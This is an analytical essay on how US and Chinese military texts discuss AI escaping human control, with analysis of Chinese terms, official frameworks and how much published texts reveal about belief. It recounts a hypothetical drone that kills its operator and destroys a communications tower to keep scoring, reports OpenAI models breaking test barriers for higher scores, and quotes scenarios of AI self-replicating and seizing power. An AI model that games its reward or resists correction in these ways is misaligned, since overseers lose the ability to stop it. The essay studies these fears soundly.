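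Neither the law nor the amendments show what officers believe. Congress can order a general to attend a meeting about AGI even if he thinks the meeting is pointless. Kraus points out that the department's own documents are less cautious about risk than the law. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows AI down.

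The Pentagon's newest name for its AI office is also weak evidence that officials expect machines to surpass people. The department renamed it the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission did not change. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that President Trump had already begun using the term as a new label for AI in general.

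### A former navy secretary and a colonel

*Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy from 1998 to 2001, has "loss of control" in its subtitle. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre works, published it. Danzig argues that armed forces pursue superior technology to make their countries safer, but that superiority is not the same as safety. He describes AI, synthetic biology and similar technologies as complex, new and opaque, and says they interact in ways that nobody can fully test. He argues that a military that relies on many of them should expect accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage, and will sooner or later lose control of something it has made.

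A computer virus or a laboratory pathogen that one country releases by accident can reach all the others, so the United States could suffer from a Chinese or Russian accident however far ahead it was. Its lead might even make such an accident more likely if rivals cut corners to catch up. Danzig doubts that a human in the loop offers much protection, because people also make mistakes and depend on information from the machines. He wants the United States to work with its rivals as well as its allies to plan for accidents.

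Judged by the four questions, Danzig is writing about malfunction and capture. Accidents and sabotage cause the losses he describes, and his argument doesn't depend on a machine resisting correction. But his cases resemble escape in two respects: the harm can spread without a fixed limit, and switching off the original system may not end it. A virus that has left the laboratory will keep spreading after the laboratory closes. Danzig shows that a defence official can fear an irreversible loss of control without believing that AI will turn against its operators.

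In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London a story about a machine that turned against its operator. According to the society's account of the talk, the Air Force had trained a simulated drone to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed. When the operator refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

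The story spread quickly, and the Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military which the Air Force had never run. But he added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton's imaginary drone meets most of the criteria for escape. Its own training caused the problem, it attacked the means of correcting it, and the operator could no longer stop it once the tower was destroyed. It falls short only on the extent of the harm, because a single drone would run out of fuel. The mechanism is sound in principle and resembles the one behind the imaginary swarm that ignored its recall. But the drone could learn to attack the operator and the tower only if a programmer had put them in the simulation as things it could hit.

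The correction means that nobody can cite the story as a case of an AI attacking its operator. It matters less to the question of belief, because the officer responsible for testing the Air Force's AI withdrew his account of the experiment but maintained that the danger was real. Still, he was only one officer repeating an idea from outside the military, and the Air Force denied the story. There is now a stronger case that such behaviour is plausible, because OpenAI's model has since broken through a barrier to get a better score.

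### What national security officials told a survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader, though rougher, idea of what American officials think. It surveyed 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials, military officers and academic experts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports that dozens of the officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher, and that nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The survey ran from late April to mid-July, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the respondents were not reacting to OpenAI's announcement.

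The respondents were closer to unanimous on nuclear weapons. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, reports that 96% wanted humans rather than AI to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% thought AI should not autonomously control nuclear command and communication systems. Like the PLA's insistence on human commanders, these views can come from fear of faulty software, a loss of responsibility or AI escaping human control.

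The survey is limited as evidence of what the armed forces believe. Its sample was not random, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The figure also combines answers from officers and civilians, who may have understood "lose control" in different ways. A respondent thinking of a runaway drone swarm and one thinking of a superintelligence could both have answered 10%. Even so, dozens of people with national security experience put the chance of losing control that high, which a reader of Directive 3000.09 would not expect.

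## What the words for losing control mean in Chinese and English

Military authors often write about losing control of AI without explaining what that would look like. In Chinese they usually write 失控 (shikong), which combines the characters for "lose" and "control". Translators render it as "loss of control", "out of control" or "runaway". Its opposite is 可控 (kekong), "controllable". Chinese authors also use 失控 for cars, wars and leaked secrets, so the word doesn't by itself show that an author means a machine breaking free of people. Only a few scattered articles support that reading.

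### 失控 and 可控 in ordinary use

Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at a civilian university, examined the word 失控 ("loss of control") for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word for AI. In general usage it means the absence of control, so its meaning depends on how much control the writer expects.

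Li distinguishes two senses of losing control. A thing may stop working according to the rules or to what people want, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. Li's proposed definition for AI joins the two with an "or", so either is enough. A drone with a faulty sensor meets the first condition, and a headquarters where nobody can effectively check the computer meets the second. An AI that has escaped meets both, but neither condition requires the machine to resist anybody.

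Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. If an army sends a drone swarm to a stretch of road and lets it choose which trucks to attack, the army has overall control of the swarm but not effective control of any single strike. An author who applied the effective control test could call the swarm 失控 even though it would turn back as soon as the army recalled it.

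Chinese diplomats use 失控 ("out of control") for crises. In February 2023, China's position paper on the war in Ukraine urged all parties to keep the crisis from worsening or even going 失控. The official English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "loss of control" in a passage on everyday uses of AI such as self-driving and medical diagnosis. It attributes the loss to improper use or external attacks, so the term here refers to a system that malfunctions or is taken over by an attacker. In May 2026, Chinese guidelines on AI agents listed "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That term would presumably cover an agent that escaped human control,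 but also one that kept placing the same order because of a fault.

An author can also describe lost control without using the word 失控. The passage on "autonomy risk" in PLA Daily's May 2020 article doesn't contain it, but describes a future in which human supervision weakens or disappears. In this scenario, AI on a fully automated battlefield quickly picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers, leaving the enemy so little time to react that each side is more tempted to strike first. A count of 失控 would miss this passage but include the Ukraine paper.

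可控 ("controllable") has just as wide a range of meanings. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that were "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which in Chinese industrial policy means that foreigners can't cut off the supply. The 2025 edition of the safety framework, as quoted by Tsinghua CISS, calls for guardrails that keep the text a model produces 可控, so that it contains nothing unexpected or unlawful. A general who asks for controllable AI may therefore mean AI that runs on Chinese chips, a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects, or a weapon that does what its operators command.

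### The civilian framework that describes escape

The 2024 framework also clearly describes escape. The last item in its list of ethical risks is that AI may acquire external resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. On the four questions, the system's own behaviour causes the loss, the system works against the people in charge of it, switching off one copy might not be enough, and the passage gives no limit to the harm.

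The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided work on the framework and on a second version, published in September 2025. The second version adds a cause to the scenario. AI may make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, then start gathering resources and copying itself. The new version also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which refers to 失控 risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. Here 失控 plainly means escape. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

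Even so, the same document also uses 失控 in another sense, warning of 失控 of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists could learn from a chatbot how to make them. In that case the chatbot is doing what its user asks. The heading of the passage on self-replicating AI uses the more exact phrase 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", instead of 失控.

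English translations can hide this difference. The Tsinghua glossary translates both 失控 and 脱离人类控制 as "loss of control", while China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, wrote of systems seeking to "break free of human control". An analyst who reads only English may not know which phrase the Chinese author used. The better phrase to look for in military writing would be 脱离人类控制, though it wouldn't be conclusive by itself, since it could also describe a drone whose radio has failed.

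The framework's remedies go somewhat further than those in PLA articles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would help against escape only if the AI couldn't interfere with it. The framework also calls for developers to test regularly whether a model could pose a risk of loss of control, which treats the danger as something that could develop inside the model. Other advice, such as keeping the final decision with humans, also appears in PLA Daily.

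The framework isn't binding, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in it. But it brought together officials, universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for readers in China. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later.

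Since September 2024, PLA authors have therefore had official Chinese wording for AI escaping human control. Rong and Hu published their article on AGI four months later but relied on Hinton instead. The military texts that foreign analysts have translated or summarized contain nothing as specific as the regulator's list, which describes AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power.

### Two sentences in PLA Daily

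Two sentences in PLA Daily in 2026 show how broadly 失控 can be used. In one, after the soldier nearly made a mistake with the chatbot, the unit leader advises using AI without crossing the line or 失控.

The other comes from the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, whose March statement the ministry published in both languages as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2026). Jiang said that the unrestricted militarization of AI, including letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, may lead to technology going 失控. He said it may even make real the disaster in *The Terminator*, an American film in which a military computer turns on humanity.

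| | The soldier and the chatbot | The ministry's warning |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the loss? | A soldier who types in restricted information | Governments that let AI decide too much |
| Does the system work against correction? | No | Not stated, but it does in the film |
| Does switching it off end the problem? | It prevents further leaks but can't recall what the soldier has sent | Not stated, but in the film people have to fight a war against the machines |
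| How far can the harm spread? | To anyone who can get at the chatbot's records | Not stated, but in the film to all of humanity |

In the unit leader's sentence, the soldier's behaviour would get out of control, and then the information would. The chatbot works normally and nobody has taken it over, so the sentence isn't about any of the four kinds of lost control.

Jiang's sentence is harder to classify. The cause he gives, people handing over decisions, suggests loss of command, and only the film suggests escape. The meaning depends largely on whether "even" (甚至) before the film's title marks the film as the most extreme form of 失控 or as something worse that might follow it. On the second interpretation, 失控 itself could be as ordinary as a weapon firing at the wrong building.

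The ministry's English version translates 技术失控 as "technological runaway" and mentions the film in a separate sentence, so the "even" disappears. It also adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. In the Chinese text, Jiang says only that people should take the lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, presents human control of weapons as the way to avoid runaway. English readers therefore get a more definite policy than Chinese readers do.

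Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about American operations against Venezuela and Iran. The technology he expected to run away was American. Of the military uses of 失控, his still comes closest to meaning escape, but only because he refers to a Hollywood film.

### The weapon that China offered to ban

In April 2018, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China's delegation announced that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) lists the five parts of the delegation's definition of these weapons. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task, and nobody can terminate it once it has started. Its effect is indiscriminate, whatever the conditions or targets. It also evolves,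 learning from its surroundings so that its abilities grow "in a way exceeding human expectations".

A machine that nobody can stop and that develops beyond what its makers expected sounds closer to escape than anything described in Directive 3000.09. Unexpected learning is one way an escape could begin. But a weapon may be impossible to terminate even if it does not resist anyone. A simple sea mine has no aims of its own, and nobody can call it back because it has no receiver.

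The definition could also miss a real escape. Suppose a navy launches an underwater drone with a working recall signal, and after weeks at sea the drone learns to ignore the signal. The ban would not cover the drone at launch, because people could still terminate it, and by the time the drone met the definition, banning it would be no use. Diplomats worried about escape would have wanted to restrict the learning even in weapons that start out with an off switch.

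In Kania's reading, hardly any real weapon would meet the definition. No military seems to want a weapon it can never stop, and indiscriminate weapons already violate the law of war. A weapon that kept learning in battle would also give the enemy a chance to teach it the wrong things. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a maker can avoid it by adding a recall button. Kania concludes that China appeared to support a ban while continuing to develop many kinds of autonomous weapons.

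That seems right, though it doesn't quite explain why China included the fifth characteristic, learning, when the other four already excluded nearly everything. Somebody in the delegation, or in the ministries behind it, had evidently thought about machines that develop in unplanned ways. But an author who wants a high threshold has no reason to stop at four conditions, so the fifth is only slight evidence of fear.

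The Chinese armed forces had a much broader definition for their own use. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A drone that searches for radars and dives on them would probably fit this definition, and it would count as an autonomous weapon system under the American directive. But it wouldn't meet China's 2018 definition if its operator could recall it. A Chinese proposal to ban autonomous weapons and a Pentagon proposal to field them may therefore refer to different weapons.

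### AGI or general-purpose AI

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so it is hard to tell whether an author who uses it is thinking of very capable AI. General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and summarizes reports, does many different jobs without necessarily matching people at most of them.

Suppose a naval journal writes that 通用人工智能 will help staff officers draft training plans by 2027. A translator who chooses "general-purpose AI" describes a navy that plans to use a chatbot. If the translator chooses "AGI" instead, the navy seems to expect machines as capable as its officers within a year or two, and a reader may wonder why it isn't worried about controlling them.

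Analysts have run into this problem. The translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* discusses an October 2025 analysis published by the research organization Jamestown, in which Matthew Johnson argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Johnson relied heavily on policy documents that use 通用人工智能. The translator thinks much of this evidence fits general-purpose AI better. For instance, China's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and governments set such targets for tools they already have or expect soon.

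In November 2024, a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mistakenly believing that Beijing was already racing for AGI could have serious consequences, because it would strengthen the case for such a programme.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the phrase always means general-purpose AI, which could have led a reader to dismiss Rong and Hu's article as another piece about useful software. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who pointed out the ambiguity in June 2025, found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top in China, but he acknowledged that he couldn't see into the defence sector.

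Their newspaper page gives clues to the meaning. One is the switch to the English letters "AGI", and another is an editor's note that describes AGI as human-level intelligence. In the afterword, the editor writes of AI developing from specialized to 通用, which the translator rendered as "general-purpose". In other texts, a comparison with human ability suggests AGI, while a contrast with specialized systems or a list of office tasks suggests the broader meaning.

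### Xi's sentence about human control

On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", in The Straits Times' wording. He spoke as China's president at a civilian conference, but he also chairs the Central Military Commission, and PLA Daily's website posted a state television video the same day with that sentence as its title. The sentence is consistent with all three readings.

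The surrounding text favours the reliability reading. In the speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi calls AI a "trusted tool" and asks for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He later says that China will keep AI 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe, reliable and controllable". The official English version, "safe, secure and controllable", omits "reliable".

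A supporter of the command reading can point to Xi's question about how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. "Human control" may also mean something narrower to the head of the Communist Party than to a computer scientist. Sheehan and Singer observe that if AI escaped human control, it would escape the Party's control too.

The word "always" gives some support to the escape reading, because it covers future machines however capable they become. The best evidence for that reading comes near the end of the speech, where Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against 失控. Like Hinton, Xi links the danger to progress. But fast progress also puts untested systems into use sooner, so a test engineer would also agree with Xi.

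The Straits Times presents Xi's sentence as a sign that concern about AI escaping human control has reached the highest level of Chinese politics. That may be true, given what the regulator had already written, but the sentence can be read in other ways. Xi didn't mention the armed forces or weapons anywhere in the speech.

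## How much a published military text can show about belief

Even a plain description of AI escaping human control would not show whether anybody in the armed forces believed it. The author may be repeating a superior's line or trying to impress foreigners, and the editors may have cut the paragraph he cared about most. A sceptic can argue that an outsider who reads PLA Daily for years learns only what the PLA lets its officers print.

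### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics argue that published military texts show what an officer is allowed to say, and nothing about what he or his institution believes. Their reasons are that the authorities approve whatever military newspapers and journals publish, that authors write with their superiors and foreign readers in mind, and that armed forces keep secret the doctrine they would follow in a war.

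Articles in PLA Daily do need approval, which is why Lim treats the newspaper as evidence of institutional commitment rather than sincerity. But approval limits what writers can say without dictating every article. Dahm describes the debates among Chinese military writers as "robust and often contrarian", and in 2021 the newspaper printed both sides of an argument about unmanned warfare. When editors allow several positions, an author's choice among them is some evidence of what the author thinks. Rong and Hu, for example, presumably chose to quote Hinton.

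In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis (2015) warns that many voices in Chinese publishing distort on purpose, to deter enemies or motivate the population. The defence ministry's remark about *The Terminator* probably belongs in this group, since it answered a question about American conduct. But an army also has to teach its own officers. Mattis argues that a military that wants fast, closely coordinated operations needs a professional discussion of equipment and tactics, which can only take place in open publications. A theory article that misled the Pentagon about AI would therefore also mislead the PLA's own officers.

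What an officer writes to please superiors can change with their priorities. While China's leaders were mainly urging the army to adopt AI, an officer gained little by warning about machines that nobody can control, so such a warning was somewhat better evidence of what the officer believed. Since Xi called in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control, the same warning has been safe to write and is therefore weaker evidence of belief.

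Secrecy is the hardest premise to answer, because foreigners can seldom compare the PLA's published writings with its secret ones. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) gives the example of the joint operations guidelines that the Central Military Commission issued in November 2020. Foreign analysts know their title and stated purpose but have never seen the full text. Outsiders do, however, have both kinds of writing for one year in the PLA's history.

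### The secret bulletins of 1961

On 5 August 1963 the US State Department released a set of secret Chinese military papers, according to *China's Secret Military Papers* (1964). Time's *The Nude on the Basketball Court, and Other Chinese Stories* reported that some came from captured Chinese junks and that Chinese Nationalist spies had probably stolen others. The set included 29 issues of a PLA bulletin from 1961. The bulletin went to regiments and higher headquarters, and only officers in the Party could read it.

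Hsieh's *Communist China's Military Doctrine and Strategy* (1963), a RAND study for the US Air Force, compared the bulletins with what was already known. She found that they held no dramatic revelations about doctrine for a careful reader of Chinese military literature. Mostly they let her state with more confidence what she had already inferred. She was partly assessing her own earlier work, since she had published a book on Chinese nuclear strategy the year before.

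China's most prominent public statements were misleading about how much the PLA feared nuclear weapons. Most of them played the weapons down as a matter of policy, so simply counting public statements would have suggested that the PLA was not much afraid. In the bulletins, however, commanders expected that a war might well begin with a surprise nuclear attack. Under an instruction of June 1961, the army was to build new barracks, warehouses and factories far from the larger cities, dispersed among hills and camouflaged. China also argued in public that small wars need not grow into large ones, while the bulletins implied that its military leaders worried they would.

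Better clues were rarer. In 1955 two generals openly voiced concern about sudden nuclear attack, and a 1957 publication on air defence called surprise attack from the air the main threat. These examples give the escape reading some support, since Rong and Hu's article might also reflect a wider private worry. But the two generals are easy to pick out now because secret papers have shown that they spoke for others. Nobody now cites the other officers of the 1950s who probably published fears that their colleagues did not share.

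The bulletins also bear on the command reading, because in them PLA leaders told their own officers what they said in public, that people rather than weapons finally decide wars. They were therefore not saying it only for foreigners. Yet they also frankly admitted in the bulletins that China lacked modern weapons. Hsieh thought the leaders had little alternative to this claim until they acquired their own nuclear force, and that it also raised morale and reinforced the Party's leadership of the army. Even a secret text may therefore not show whether its writers believed what they wrote.

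The secret papers also left information out. When Marshal Ye Jianying reported what share of the air force's planes had been grounded, the bulletin printed "XX" in place of the percentage.

Open sources were a worse guide to politics than to doctrine. A companion article, also called *China's Secret Military Papers*, describes how hard it had been to separate fact from propaganda about the methods China's rulers used to keep control. PLA Daily may likewise be an unreliable source on how the Party thinks about its control of the army. Researchers have no comparable set of internal papers on military AI.

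### Public warnings and later conduct

Analysts have more often compared Chinese texts with what China did next. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) traces how official warnings became more explicit before China fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and against Vietnam in 1979. On 25 December 1978 the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, told Vietnam not to complain later that China had given no clear warning. The PLA attacked on 17 February 1979. The warnings did not reveal where or when it would strike.

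China issued similar warnings over Taiwan in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04. It fired test missiles in 1995–96 but did not attack in any of these cases, so a reader who took each warning as a forecast of war would have been wrong every time. The cases don't show that China was bluffing, though, because a warning meant to deter has arguably worked if no war follows.

Wong (2026), in *Forecasting the use of force*, measured how often 19 threatening phrases occurred in 1,111 People's Daily articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022. When the share of such phrases rose by one percentage point, the odds of a military escalation the next day were about 2.7 times as high. One point is a large rise, because even the most threatening article reached only about two percent. The escalations come from a database that classifies news reports, and since China fought no war over Taiwan in those years, some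 of the events it labels as fighting were presumably minor or misclassified. Still, the result is some evidence that official Chinese rhetoric carries information about military action.

Failures to predict China's actions are at least as instructive as successes. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* notes that Xi pledged in 2015 not to militarize the Spratly Islands, but satellite pictures soon showed that China was doing so. Morris adds that China's test of an orbital missile, reported in 2021, and the speed of its nuclear build-up surprised American officials. Morris calls doctrinal writings "guideposts, not predictors" and does not claim that better access to Chinese texts would have prevented the surprise.

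None of this evidence tests articles in which military academics speculate about AGI. Threats in the Party's newspaper concern a known dispute and the coming days or months, and the government wants its opponent to believe them. An essay on the wars of the 2040s may be sincere and still have no effect on what the PLA buys or orders. On this record, open military texts have been a fair guide to general doctrine, at least in 1961, but a poor one to specific plans and to anything the leadership had a reason to hide.

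### Which texts carry most weight

A reader can give more weight to a text if more officials had to agree on it and somebody has to act on it. The table ranks five kinds of text, from most weight to least.

| Kind of text | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directive or law | What the armed forces must do, and which dangers officials thought worth a rule | Fears outside its scope, or whether units obey it |
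| Official textbook | What the institution teaches its officers | What has changed since the last edition |
| Senior officer's journal article | What an informed insider thinks worth arguing to colleagues | Whether the institution agrees |
| Newspaper theory page | Which ideas the army lets its officers discuss | Whether any commander plans on them |
| Commentary | Which opinions are in circulation | Policy, unless better sources confirm it |

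According to Mattis, a book with an editorial committee is more likely to be authoritative than one with individually named authors, because the relevant departments will have coordinated its contents. Morris considers the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Sciences, the most authoritative edition available, although the National Defense University published its own version in 2020. Such books go out of date, and the main textbook on campaigns, from 2006, leaves out AI. Mattis also warns that PLA publications often fail to distinguish what the PLA can do from what it would like to do.

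Rong and Hu's article belongs in the fourth row. Dahm calls PLA Daily's essays "far from authoritative guidance", though publication implies the military establishment's tacit endorsement. Godwin and Miller distinguish editorials and "commentator" articles, which represent the newspaper as an institution, from signed articles, which do not. By that standard, Rong and Hu were expressing their own views, with permission to publish them.

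Commentary is the easiest kind of text to overrate. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist tabloid Global Times, wrote in 2022 that China's military would be justified in using force to stop Nancy Pelosi's plane from landing in Taipei. The Diplomat's *China US Policy Signaling and Perceptions* (2025) reports that both American and Chinese interviewees were divided over whether this was an authoritative signal, and that the Pentagon took it seriously. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) had examined Hu's earlier threats against Australia and concluded, partly because no other official outlet had amplified them, that he was acting on his own initiative.

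The table omits leaders' speeches because they rank high on authority but much lower on candour. Godwin and Miller place the Party's general secretary at the top of their hierarchy, which is right for working out who can commit China to a position. But the general secretary also made the pledge about the Spratlys. A staff officer writing for forty colleagues has less authority but perhaps also less reason to mislead.

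The ranking also shows why it is misleading to compare Directive 3000.09 with a PLA essay and conclude that the Chinese worry more about superintelligence. The directive binds the US Department of Defense and is fully public. Its Chinese counterpart would be a regulation from the Central Military Commission. If the commission has one on autonomous weapons, it may be as inaccessible as the 2020 guidelines.

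Godwin and Miller's study is roughly the American counterpart of Rong and Hu's article. It came from the US National Defense University, with a notice that the opinions do not necessarily represent the Defense Department and that the text was "cleared for public release". American military academics therefore also publish with permission. A Chinese analyst who quoted the study as Pentagon policy would be making the same mistake as an American who quoted Rong and Hu as PLA doctrine. Colonel Hamilton's talk in London is also a fair comparison, since he too raised a danger in public without committing his service to anything.

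### Repetition, borrowing and translation

When a leader coins a phrase, officers repeat it. The Diplomat notes that on the Chinese side many different messengers generally deliver the same basic message. The Asan Forum similarly argues that the content of "Xi Jinping Thought" matters less than the requirement that everyone recite it. If PLA Daily prints fifty articles next year containing Xi's sentence about human control, the number will mainly measure Xi's authority. Repetition still helps to show that a line is official, a sign that Hu's threats against Australia lacked.

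PLA authors openly borrow foreign ideas, and foreign readers make a different error when they find their own ideas in Chinese texts and take them for confirmation. Dahm found PLA authors using the American "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) and a concept of parallel warfare, also from the United States. Morris and Gao describe PLA researchers who rely on Western scholars when they argue that AI can strengthen deterrence.

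The clearest case of a Western claim being mistaken for a Chinese one concerns nuclear warheads. In 2011 a Georgetown University project suggested that China might have as many as 3,000, about ten times the usual estimate, and cited Chinese blog posts. In The Diplomat's *Maybe Trust, Definitely Verify* (2012), the political scientist Taylor Fravel recounts how Greg Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the figure through libraries. A junior American naval officer had published the data in 1986. A Hong Kong magazine reprinted it in 1995, someone posted it anonymously on an internet bulletin board, and Chinese forums recycled it for a decade. Fravel calls this "information laundering". In the same way, a PLA newspaper could repeat the doubts of Hinton, a Canadian scientist, about controlling a more intelligent machine, and someone at an American hearing could then cite them as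 evidence of what the Chinese fear.

Translators add a further distortion by choosing which articles to translate. They will translate an article on whether people can control AGI sooner than one on labelling sonar recordings. PLA Daily printed more than 2,500 articles mentioning AI in 2025. Suppose English readers see twenty of them, and five warn about losing control of AI. Those readers may think a quarter of PLA writing on AI is about losing control, when the true share could be under one percent.

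The selection of available texts has probably become less balanced. For decades a US government service translated foreign newspapers, broadcasts and military writings in bulk and made them available to universities. Morris reports that the CIA closed the main public channel for these translations in 2013. Commercial providers have little reason to translate obscure military journals. China has also withdrawn its navy and air force newspapers from foreign readers, and apparently the journal *China Military Science*.

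Even with a full set of translations, analysts can miss evidence they are not looking for. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, reviews a 1959 book that used German documents to check what American analysts had inferred from Nazi propaganda. In 1942 nobody had told the analysts to look for German concern about North Africa, where the Allies were about to land, and they kept searching for signs of worry about the English Channel and northern Europe.

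### What silence can mean

If PLA authors rarely mention AI escaping control, they may not be thinking about it, may be unable to publish on it, or may discuss it only in secret. Hsieh faced the same problem in 1963, when she noticed that even the secret bulletins hardly covered how a nuclear war would unfold. She allowed that China might have a large restricted literature on such questions, but thought it more likely that an army without advanced weapons had no motive to explore them. A PLA without AI capable of escaping would have a similar reason not to explore the possibility, though a weaker one since OpenAI's models broke out of their tests.

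Lim found that PLA Daily never links Xi's purges to bad data for military AI. That link may be an example of an unprintable idea. Ignorance can hardly be the whole explanation for the omission. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership at least knows that units fake their reports.

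If a Chinese military text doesn't mention that AI could escape control, censorship is unlikely to be the reason, because Chinese civilian agencies have published the general idea. But a report of an actual incident, such as a PLA planning program evading a shutdown during a test, would be a military secret, and rules in force since March 2025 forbid anyone to publish undisclosed details of weapons tests online. The absence of such reports therefore shows almost nothing about whether incidents have happened.

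Silence in the military press has consequences whatever its cause. As Lim points out, an army cannot use its press to debate a problem or spread a remedy if the press may not name the problem. Even if a few generals in Beijing knew all about AI that resists shutdown, the major who runs the software in Nanjing would have learned nothing from them.

### An inference with numbers

An analyst can calculate how much an essay or a rule should change their mind. The percentages here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose the analyst initially sees a 20% chance that a defence establishment believes AI may escape human control. Among 1,000 imaginary establishments, 200 would hold the belief and 800 would not.

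Suppose 60% of the 200 believers would allow an essay about uncontrollable AI to appear. Suppose 40% of the 800 others would too, because the subject is fashionable and newspapers need articles. That makes 120 essays from believers and 320 from the rest. If the analyst finds such an essay, the chance that it comes from a believer is 120 out of 440, or about 27%. The chance was 20% without the essay, so the essay is only weak evidence of belief.

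Suppose the establishment adopts a burdensome rule that every headquarters must keep a hand-operated cut-off its AI cannot reach, and must work without AI for one week each month. If 30% of the 200 believers and only 3% of the 800 others would adopt this rule, 60 believers and 24 non-believers have it. The chance that the establishment is a believer rises from 20% to 60 out of 84, or about 71%.

The rule's burden alone doesn't make it strong evidence of belief, because a week without AI is also good practice for a war in which the enemy jams the network. If 20% of non-believers would adopt the rule for that reason, 160 of them have it, and the chance of belief falls back to 60 out of 220, or about 27%, the same as for the essay. An analyst who finds a burdensome precaution therefore still has to ask what other purposes it serves.

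Ten essays would be strong evidence if each author had reached the conclusion separately. If each essay shifted the odds as much as the first, the chance that the establishment believes the conclusion would rise from 20% to about 94%. But once editors have approved a line, other officers will repeat it whether or not the establishment believes it, so the next nine essays leave the estimate at about 27%, where it stood after the first. An eleventh essay might add something if it came from another institution and gave a new reason, or if it proposed a remedy that only makes sense for a machine that resists control.

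The analyst can apply the same numbers to the absence of a text. Finding no essay lowers the chance of belief from 20% to about 14%. If no rule exists, the chance falls only to about 15%, because most establishments that hold the belief would not have adopted one anyway. If half of all such rules are secret, failing to find one lowers the chance only to about 18%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. An analyst who begins at 5% instead of 20% would reach only 7% after reading the essay and 34% after finding the costly rule. Two analysts can therefore agree on how strong a document is as evidence and still disagree about what the army that issued it believes.

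## Whether the armed forces act as their warnings suggest

Besides publishing texts, armed forces buy equipment, sign contracts and set rules. These actions help distinguish between the three readings only if the readings predict different conduct.

| Reading | What the armed force should do | What would count against the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Test AI systems hard, then field those that pass | Fielding before testing, or cutting the testers' budget |
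| Command | Make a named officer approve important decisions, even where this costs time | Letting AI decide where an officer had time to |
| Escape | Contain the most capable systems and build cut-offs that they can't interfere with | Giving the newest models wide access as soon as they appear |

The predictions overlap, because an officer who has to approve each strike will also catch some of the machine's errors, and a cut-off outside the software would stop a faulty weapon as well as a disobedient one.

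A government can believe AI might escape and still field it quickly. If its generals expect the enemy to field AI anyway, they may prefer a small chance of losing control to a large chance of losing a war. From outside, that government would look much like one that had never thought about escape. Fast deployment therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim that a government believes AI might escape.

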